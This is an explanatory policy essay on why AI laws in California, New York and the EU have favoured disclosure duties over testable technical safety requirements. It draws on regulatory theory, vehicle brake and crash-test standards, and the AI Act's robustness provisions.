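# Why enforceable technical safety requirements for AI lag behind transparency mandates

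## What makes a technical safety requirement enforceable?

A technical safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal rule that requires a developer's model or system to meet a stated level of safety, such as a level of resistance to attack, that an outsider can test. A transparency mandate requires the developer to publish documents about its models or to report incidents. For the most advanced models, legislators have written far more transparency mandates than technical safety requirements. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, does require robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Robustness means how well a system keeps its performance when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. But the European standards that should define these requirements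 in engineering terms are behind schedule.

It is hard to tell whether missing science or political choice causes this gap without knowing what a rule must contain before an authority can penalise anyone for breaking it. Regulators of cars, food and chemicals worked out much of this decades ago.

### Four types of requirement

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether the regulator steps in when a firm plans its work, when it carries the work out, or when the results reach other people. A process requirement ("management-based" in the paper's terms) applies to planning. The firm must run a procedure such as a hazard analysis, but the law does not fix the outcome. A design requirement ("technology-based") obliges the firm to build in a named feature or control. A performance requirement fixes a result on a stated test and leaves the means to the firm.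 A disclosure duty can be added as a fourth type, which requires the firm to publish or report information but sets no level of safety.

The American rules on car brakes contain three of the four types. *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its federal regulations), requires a car to have foot-operated brakes on all wheels, which is a design requirement. The car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, which is a performance requirement. It must also carry a warning by the brake-fluid cap, in letters at least 3.2 mm high, that names the right fluid, which is a disclosure duty.

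Food safety offers a familiar example of a process requirement. American meat inspectors long relied on sight and smell, which are poor ways to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry plants to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant maps its production, lists what could go wrong at each stage, and picks the points where it can control the hazard. It sets its own limit for each point, checks it on a schedule, corrects any breach and keeps records. Inspectors can read the plan and records and take samples, and they can find a violation if the plan falls short of the government's criteria or if contaminated food leaves the plant. Other process requirements are less binding. A Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer describe requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but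 they don't have to follow it, and the public never sees it.

Their scheme has no separate stage for disclosure. If a legislature wants the public to be better informed, the scheme treats the information as the goal of the rule. If the legislature wants managers to notice and reduce the harm they do, the scheme classes disclosure as an elementary form of management-based regulation, because the firm has to gather facts but need not use them to make a plan.

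On their account, the right type of requirement depends on two conditions. Performance requirements need results that the government can measure cheaply, or a good proxy. For example, a regulator can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. Design requirements need firms that operate in similar ways and use stable technology. Where both conditions fail, the theoretical case for process requirements is strongest, because the firm knows much more about its hazards than the regulator does. Advanced AI looks like such an industry. Developers change their methods within months, and nobody can cheaply measure the harm a model will go on to do. So even a lawmaker who is willing to impose strict rules might end up writing process requirements. Under the same theory, however, firms will probably not carry out costly plans for the public's benefit unless the regulator can make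 sure they do.

### The six parts of a performance requirement

The brake standard has all six parts that a performance requirement needs before an authority can penalise anyone under it: the system covered, the property tested, the test method, the acceptance criterion (the value or condition that separates a pass from a fail), the tester and the sanction.

The braking standard covers passenger cars built since September 2000 and, since September 2002, other light vehicles of up to 3,500 kg fully loaded. Its stated purpose is "safe braking performance", but the test measures only the distance a vehicle travels between the first force on the brake control and a full stop.

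Most of the text describes the test method. In the basic test, the brakes are run in with 200 stops and then start at between 65 °C and 100 °C. The air must be between 0 °C and 40 °C, the wind no stronger than 5 metres per second, and the road must have a set friction, measured with a standard reference tyre. The driver presses the pedal with a force of 65 to 500 newtons, stays inside a lane 3.5 metres wide, and may not lock a wheel for more than a tenth of a second at speeds above 15 km/h. The vehicle makes six stops fully loaded and six lightly loaded.

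The acceptance criterion is 70 metres. For vehicles too slow to reach 100 km/h, the limit follows from a formula,

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²,

where V is the test speed in km/h and S the stopping distance in metres. At 100 km/h it gives 10 + 60 = 70, and at 90 km/h it gives 57.6. One good stop out of the six is enough. That small clause does as much work as the number, because a rule that all six stops must succeed would be a good deal stricter at the same 70 metres.

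*The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that the agency enforces its standards by testing vehicles to the written procedure. The eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* sets a penalty of up to $27,874 for each violation, counts every vehicle as a separate violation, and caps the total for a related series of violations at $139,356,994. A manufacturer fined the maximum for each car would reach the cap at about 5,000 cars.

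Now take a rule that reads, in full, "the model shall be robust".

| Part | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|
| System covered | The bare model, or the product with its filters and tools; whether an update makes a new system |
| Property | Robustness to accidents, to attackers or to both; which behaviour counts as a failure |
| Test method | Which inputs or attacks, how many attempts, and how much skill and time behind them |
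| Acceptance criterion | What share of failures is tolerable, and whether one failure is too many |
| Tester | The developer, a hired auditor or a public body, and with what access to the model |
| Sanction | The size of the penalty, and whether it runs per model, per user or per day |

A parliament can simply decide who does the testing, what sanctions apply and most of what the requirement covers. It can also decide how much failure to tolerate, but that limit means little without a test method that gives consistent results when repeated.

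American carmakers once defeated a safety rule because its test dummy was not specified precisely enough. In 1970 NHTSA moved to require cars that protect occupants in a crash without the occupants having to do anything, which in practice meant airbags. The rule set dates, crash speeds and limits on the forces that a test dummy could suffer. The manufacturers sued, and in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) the 6th Circuit rejected most of their arguments. It held that the agency could force companies to develop technology they did not yet have. But it struck down the dummy specification, which NHTSA had borrowed from an engineering society and conceded was incomplete, because differences between dummies could change the result of a test.

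The statute, today the United States Code's *Standards* (2018), requires every vehicle standard to be practicable, to meet the need for safety and to "be stated in objective terms". The majority took "objective" to mean that a test gives identical results under identical conditions, that a rational procedure can demonstrate compliance decisively, and that instrument readings decide the result, not "the subjective opinions of human beings". NHTSA had promised not to hold a failed test against a manufacturer if the test dummies explained the failure. The court called this assurance illusory because agency staff would have to judge what had caused the failure. It ordered NHTSA to delay the airbag requirement until a reasonable time after it had issued a proper specification for the dummies.

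Judge Miller dissented, arguing that Congress required only a measurable standard and that industry could help develop the test equipment later. He wrote that the majority's reading would indefinitely delay a device that held real promise of saving lives. *Chrysler* is no precedent for AI law, because the statute binds only the vehicle regulator. But AI regulation raises the same question of whether the state must have a working test before it sets a required level, or can set the level first and have industry help build the test.

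NHTSA responded by building the instrument. In 1973 it added a new part to the federal regulations for crash-test dummy specifications, and Rhule and colleagues describe how a dummy is now evaluated before it is included. Staff take several dummies apart and check every piece against engineering drawings. On a dummy of a ten-year-old child, the weight of the head may vary by little more than one per cent. Staff also strike dummies from different makers repeatedly to check whether each one responds consistently and whether they all respond alike. For one lower-leg design, responses had to fall within 10 per cent of the average. Laboratories typically repeat such checks immediately before and after a crash test.

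The agency also checks "biofidelity", the dummy's likeness to a human body. The manufacturers had argued in 1972 that the dummy predicted human injury poorly, but the court did not decide the point because the dummy had already failed on consistency. The two faults are separate, since a test can give the same reading every time and still measure the wrong thing.

### The European chain from law to standard

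Since 1985, under the "New Approach", EU product legislation has set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, explains. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the process works as follows.

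1. The law states an essential requirement in general words, for instance that a high-risk AI system be robust.
2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to the recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), specifying which legal requirements the standards should cover. Its AI request, adopted in May 2023, went to CEN and CENELEC and spans ten subjects, including robustness and cybersecurity.
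3. The standards bodies draft. A joint committee called JTC 21 does this for AI, with experts from industry, academia and civil society who join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text. At a stage called public enquiry, national bodies comment and vote on the draft.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
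5. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes the effect as a shift in the burden of proof: the authorities have to show that the product breaks the law.

The AI Act's *Article 40* limits the benefit to the requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards* page, using the standards is voluntary and manufacturers may choose another technical solution, but the legal requirements remain mandatory. Once a requirement applies, it therefore binds a provider whether or not a standard exists. Without a standard, the provider must make its own case in the conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body checks that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. Under *Article 41* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the Commission may also adopt "common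 specifications" on certain conditions.

A cited standard need not contain a pass threshold. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for clear, verifiable requirements and notes that a document offering only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. Yet it doubts that a standard could prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, and expects standards to specify how a provider should choose its metrics and under what conditions it should test. Such a standard would be largely a process requirement, and the provider would set its own acceptance criterion, much as a meat plant sets its own limits.

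### Duties without a fixed test

A law can be binding without an agreed test for compliance. When a law requires "reasonable care" or an "appropriate level" of security, a court or an authority decides whether a firm did enough, usually after something has gone wrong.

A safety requirement can be enforceable without a metric. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans systems that providers intend for generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also bans any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the explanatory recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and possible measures include refusal training,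 content filters and abuse detection. The recital sets no tolerable failure rate or test procedure, but a provider that sells an image generator which readily produces such material and has no safeguards has plainly broken the rule.

An open-ended duty is harder to enforce in borderline cases. A carmaker can find out on a test track whether it complies before it sells any cars. An AI provider with mediocre filters may find out only when an authority or a judge disagrees with its own assessment. The case is then decided by human opinion, which the 6th Circuit would not allow in a crash test. An open-ended duty does keep pace with the technology, since the state of the art advances as safeguards improve, whereas a limit of 70 metres stays the same until somebody amends the regulation. But Coglianese and Lazer note that liability for harm sometimes fails by itself to make firms act in society's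 interest, with pollution as the chief example. And an authority that wants to stop a doubtful model before its release has to argue, without an agreed measure, that the safeguards fall short.

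## Where have lawmakers chosen disclosure over technical requirements, and why?

California, New York and the European Union each had a technical safety rule for AI in a bill or statute, then dropped or postponed it while the duties to publish and report went ahead. The two American states dropped open-ended duties that had no fixed test. The EU postponed requirements that its standards bodies are still turning into engineering terms. A shortage of agreed tests can therefore explain the EU's delay better than the states' decisions, because a legislature without a test cannot sensibly set a pass mark but can still forbid unreasonable risk, as negligence law does.

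### California

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both of California's bills on the most advanced models. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models that a developer made by training such a model further with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar gravity.

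The bill combined several types of requirement. Before training a model, a developer had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, which is a design requirement. The developer also had an open-ended duty to protect the model against theft and misuse with "reasonable" cybersecurity, and a process requirement to write and follow a safety and security protocol. It could not release the model, or use it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The public would have seen a redacted protocol, and the attorney general could have requested the full version.

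None of these duties specified a test and a passing score. The developer had to name its own testing procedure and take reasonable care that the procedure could reveal an unreasonable risk. But the protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. An auditor could therefore have held a developer to criteria the developer had written itself, much as American meat inspectors hold a plant to its own limits. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, described the safeguards as mostly a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. The shutdown capability and the ban on risky releases went further.

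The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the vetoed bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, that comes to $10 million and $30 million.

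The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. Its text is in the AGORA database of AI laws, under *California SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 uses the same cutoff of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These companies must write and publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes their approach to ten subjects. The subjects include the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities, the measures they take when a model reaches one, their use of outside assessors, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a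 trained model). The law does not set the thresholds or specify how well the measures must work.

Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, listing details such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger.

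Two provisions go further than disclosure. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can enforce both, although each large developer chooses what to promise in its framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. In the law's findings, the legislators wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

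An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than the final text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed the July 2025 version and observed that it did not prescribe any particular standards for developers' plans. That version did require developers to describe their testing procedures and to report how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. If a developer released a model despite a catastrophic risk, it had to publish its reasons, so the release would have been lawful as long as the developer explained it. The final text requires neither the reproducibility report nor the published reasons, and it refers to "assessments" where the draft referred to tests.

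The committee also proposed yearly outside audits from 2030, a date it chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. It wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, while SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. The law that Newsom signed includes neither the audits nor the shutdown disclosure.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was initially stricter than SB 53. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) describes the version the legislature passed on 12 June 2025. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. These companies had to have a safety and security protocol before deploying a model, record their tests and results, and put appropriate safeguards in place. They could not deploy a model that would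 create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Gluck noted that neither state's bill required any specific test. The New York ban therefore resembled the one in SB 1047, and a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes New York's custom of chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill after legislative leaders agree to pass a second one that changes it. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, settled on a version that took most of its wording from California's law but kept some of New York's own provisions. Hochul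 signed the original act on 19 December 2025, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records it as enacted with the deployment ban. The ban stayed on the statute book for about three months, until she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the changes. The amended act drops the deployment ban and replaces the safety protocol with a frontier AI framework modeled on California's. It no longer covers smaller models that a developer trains to imitate a frontier model. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

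Lawyers' accounts disagree about whether the amendments also removed an audit duty. Cooley reports that the original law required a yearly independent audit. MultiState writes that the bill required one when it was introduced, but that an amendment removed the requirement before the legislature's final vote. MultiState's account, in which the legislature rather than the governor dropped the audit, is probably right. Gluck's comparison of the June text shows only a yearly review by the developer itself, as does Willkie's July 2025 summary, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025).

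The amended act is in some ways stricter than SB 53. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can be three times as high. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may issue regulations. Before large developers develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, they must also pay towards the office's costs and file a disclosure statement listing names, addresses, certain owners and contact points. New York can therefore still forbid the release of a model if its developer hasn't filed the statement or paid the fee, but it can't do so on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

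| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

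The new RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The European Union

The EU has kept its technical requirements but postponed them. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them. Marking is a design requirement, though its purpose is to inform. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but companies whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking.

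The rules for high-risk systems, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, were due to start applying on the same August day. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, must now comply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

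The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the Official Journal does not support this.

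In the recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, the legislators blamed the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and member states' delay in setting up supervisory authorities. They judged that these delays put the start of the rules at risk and would raise compliance costs too far. Only the first delay has to do with measurement, since a government can appoint a supervisor without knowing how to test a model. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, only one harmonised standard had come out, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

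The new dates do not depend on the standards. If the drafts are still unfinished in December 2027, the requirements will apply anyway unless legislators amend the act again.

The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the robustness requirement. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption eventually, but the extra months let more systems qualify for it.

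### Did lawmakers lack a test?

The simplest explanation for this pattern is that legislators cannot require a model to pass a technical test that nobody has agreed on, so they require disclosure instead.

The European case fits this explanation best. The requirement was already law when standards bodies were asked in 2023 to write the standards. They missed two deadlines, and legislators then postponed the requirement, citing the missing standards as one reason. Without standards, each company would have had to defend its own idea of adequate robustness to a national authority, and some countries had not yet set one up.

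But the same regulation contains the open-ended ban on AI systems without adequate safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, which does not depend on a standard. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the legislators signed the regulation. They cited an urgent need to explicitly prohibit nudification apps.

The comparison is imperfect because anyone can recognise a forbidden image, while robustness means different things for a hiring tool and a heart monitor. A court could judge an image generator by its worst outputs but would need expert evidence to decide whether a heart monitor fails too often. Still, the ban shows that European legislators will impose a technical duty without a finished test if they want the result enough.

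The technical explanation is weaker in California. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) did write that a California law must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he objected to a solution that was not informed by an analysis of how AI capabilities were likely to develop. He also pointed to guidance that the federal government's AI Safety Institute was still preparing. In effect, he argued for waiting until more was known.

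Newsom's main objection, however, was that the bill covered only large and expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not argue that testing for unreasonable risk was impossible, and he did not discuss the shutdown capability or the audits. He wrote that safety protocols must be adopted and that consequences for bad actors must be "clear and enforceable".

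SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same defect he described in the bill he vetoed. It also covers models based on the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold, and ignores the setting in which people use them. The main difference between the two bills is what they require developers to do. If the choice of models had been the decisive problem, the second bill would probably have used different criteria.

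Newsom's position is defensible because a crude size limit does less damage when the duties attached to it are light, and a law that promises only information is less likely to give false comfort. He had also obtained some of the evidence he asked for. After the veto he convened an expert working group, and SB 53 drew on its June 2025 report. But according to MultiState, that report called transparency and independent risk assessment essential and recommended third-party audits. The Assembly committee was ready to require audits from 2030. A shortage of qualified auditors could justify that delay, but it does not explain why the final law requires no audits.

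Hochul came closer to a technical objection. In the memorandum she issued when she signed the RAISE Act, she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable risk". A company deciding whether to release a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would want to know in advance what the phrase means, and no test could determine that.

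The ban's vagueness can explain why Hochul wanted changes, but not why lawmakers deleted it, because they could have made it more specific. New York was creating an office with power to issue regulations. Lawmakers could have told the office to define unreasonable risk, or to recognise certain safeguards as sufficient, and delayed the ban until it had done so. Under the act, the office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements".

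### Industry opposition and the fear of losing it

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* gives the most direct political explanation. It argues that the decision to leave the release ban out of SB 53 was "political rather than technical", and that policymakers either thought disclosure would be enough or could not get more. The essay gives two causes. First, the companies concerned are among the most valuable in history and employ skilled lobbyists, and a ban on releases would threaten their business, while disclosure only costs them money. Second, lawmakers hold a theory, familiar from securities regulation, that published information will discipline companies through investors, customers and reputation.

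The essay wrongly describes SB 1047 as prohibiting the deployment of models that failed "defined safety tests", which it calls a performance standard. The bill let developers choose their own tests and forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Correcting this makes the essay's conclusion more plausible, because a lack of good tests would have been a strong reason to drop a ban that relied on defined ones. But the essay still infers motives from who the companies are and what they stood to lose, and it cites no record of anyone asking for the ban to be removed.

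The industry was divided over SB 1047. According to Engadget, the Chamber of Commerce was among the organisations that urged Newsom to veto it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill over concerns that it might hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. At least one leading developer therefore thought it could accept a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

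Newsom's statements show that he was considering the state's economy. Early in the veto message, he noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. When he signed SB 53, his office titled the announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). These statements are consistent with a fear that companies would invest elsewhere, but a California governor would say similar things about almost any technology bill, and Newsom never claimed that any company had threatened to leave.

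It is hard to tell from such evidence how much the lobbying achieved, because a governor may agree with an industry without having been persuaded by it. Trade groups also fought the disclosure bill, SB 53. The Assembly committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade organisations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. The bill became law despite the trade groups' opposition, but it cannot be used to stop a product.

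The legislatures of California and New York both voted to ban unreasonably risky releases. California's governor vetoed the ban, and New York's governor made its removal one of her conditions for signing. If the lack of a test had been an obvious obstacle, it might have stopped the legislators too, since they had months of hearings in which to learn about it. They may have passed a rule they knew was hard to apply and left the governors to deal with the consequences. But the outcome depended on the two governors' views, and a different governor could have signed either bill as it stood.

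New York's choice is weaker evidence than it seems, because its lawmakers did not weigh disclosure against technical requirements from scratch. They copied large parts of California's finished law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Having the same duties in two large states is convenient for companies and easy for a governor to defend. Hochul refused the ban on releases but accepted stricter disclosure than California. The shorter reporting deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and new supervisory office suggest that she was not simply looking for the weakest law available.

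In Europe, the evidence for a political explanation is mostly the language used around the amendment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes talk of simplification, reducing burdens and protecting competitiveness, and the regulation itself lists enhancing competitiveness and innovation among its aims. Raposo thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were more cosmetic than real and only bought time. If that is right, the missing standards gave the EU an opportunity to postpone rules that many people already considered too burdensome. But the same text added a new prohibition and gave the EU's AI Office the power to inspect companies' premises and fine them, which a legislature that only wanted to relieve industry would be unlikely to do. It also left the robustness and cybersecurity requirements in the act.

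### Federal pressure on the states

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to contest state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Cooley and Davis Wright Tremaine both report that the White House has since urged Congress to pre-empt, or override by federal statute, state AI laws. The administration's proposal would cover state laws that regulate "AI development".

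The order may have made a lighter law more attractive in Albany. A state that expects to defend its law in federal court has reason to remove the most burdensome parts and stay close to a law already in force in another large state. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because Hochul's stated complaint was about specificity.

The threat of federal pre-emption explains little about California's choice of disclosure. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, under a different president, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress failed to act. He signed SB 53 more than two months before the executive order. Choosing disclosure also does not protect a state from federal pressure, which is directed at state regulation of AI in general. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the two state laws prime targets for a federal challenge, although neither now bans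 risky releases.

### Legal objections to disclosure

Lawmakers probably didn't choose disclosure mainly to avoid lawsuits, because disclosure laws can be challenged under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts generally let a state require plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, such as a warning on a car's brake-fluid cap, but they apply much stricter scrutiny to a law that makes a company give its opinion on a disputed matter.

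In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the owner of the social network X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The 9th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reporting provisions probably violated the First Amendment. AI companies have started to make the same argument. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing in part that the law compels speech.

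Parts of SB 53 look safe from this objection because they require plain facts, such as a model's release date or the languages it supports. A summary of how likely a model is to contribute to mass deaths is closer to an opinion on a question that divides experts, and a developer could argue that the state may not force it to publish that opinion. California could answer that the law doesn't prescribe a view of the risk and only requires companies to describe assessments they have already made. The law also allows redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

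A rule requiring developers to be able to switch off their models does not compel speech, so it avoids this objection. A ban on releasing a model might face its own free-speech challenge if a court treated the model or its output as protected expression. Disclosure therefore has no clear legal advantage over the duties that California and New York gave up, but it does have the advantage that a company can comply and still release its model.

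## What would a measurable robustness requirement need to specify?

Article 15 of the AI Act contains the robustness requirement that the EU postponed. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If the system keeps learning after release, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it.

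Article 15 and the provisions around it settle three of the six parts of a performance requirement. They apply to the whole high-risk system rather than the model alone. Most providers may assess their own systems, while some need an outside body. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. The law leaves open the property to be tested, the test method and the acceptance criterion.

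In machine learning, "accuracy" is the share of predictions that are correct. The Commission's request to the standards bodies instead uses the word for a system's ability to do its intended task, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains. Providers must list the metrics they use, justify them, and state the accuracy they expect overall and for relevant groups of people. But they choose the metrics themselves, and the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

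EU product law is supposed to be precise enough for an authority to judge compliance even where no standard exists. The word "appropriate" in Article 15 gives the authority little basis for judging a system unless it is plainly bad. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

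### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a robustness test must first specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system has to withstand ("robustness to what"). ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an international technical report on neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no laboratory can test.

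The choice of metric depends on which mistakes matter. A filter that selects videos for children needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shop trying to catch thieves may prefer high recall, meaning that the system finds most of the real cases, even if it also raises false alarms. A robustness test compares the chosen metric before and after a disturbance.

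A robustness requirement would probably have to set a minimum score on disturbed inputs as well as limit how far the score drops when inputs are disturbed. If one system falls from 95 to 90 per cent and another from 80 to 78, the second is more stable, but the first is still much better on the disturbed inputs.

On the second question, researchers usually separate natural from adversarial robustness. Natural changes arise without anyone intending them, such as image noise, a new scanner or a different population of patients. Adversarial changes are deliberate attempts to make the system fail. A self-driving car has to cope with both, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not need to worry about attackers. (Inputs crafted to cause mistakes also fall under a separate draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial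 intelligence*.)

Tamponi and colleagues name three "contextual drivers" that determine which changes matter and how to test for them:

- The use case covers the field, the task and the place where people will use the system. A hospital system may need to handle different scanner settings or patients who have several illnesses at once.
- The data determine what a disturbance looks like. In images it may be blur or bad weather, and in text it may be a typing error, a swapped word or a change of style.
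- The model matters because designs differ in their weak points. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, has improved accuracy in some models while making them easier to attack.

Two studies tested the robustness of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers subjected a network that looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides to six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on both Chinese and American X-rays. Both studies measured how well the network separated diseased from healthy images, with and without the attacks or the change of country. A hospital could call either network "tested for robustness", even though the kidney study didn't test whether its network copes with foreign patients and the tuberculosis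 study didn't test whether its network resists tampering.

The proposed solution is layered standards. General ("horizontal") standards would fix the vocabulary and principles. Standards for each domain would list the disturbances to expect at each stage of a system's life, with their causes and remedies. The standards bodies would also keep an up-to-date repository of good practices, benchmarks and test environments, and providers could propose new methods for it.

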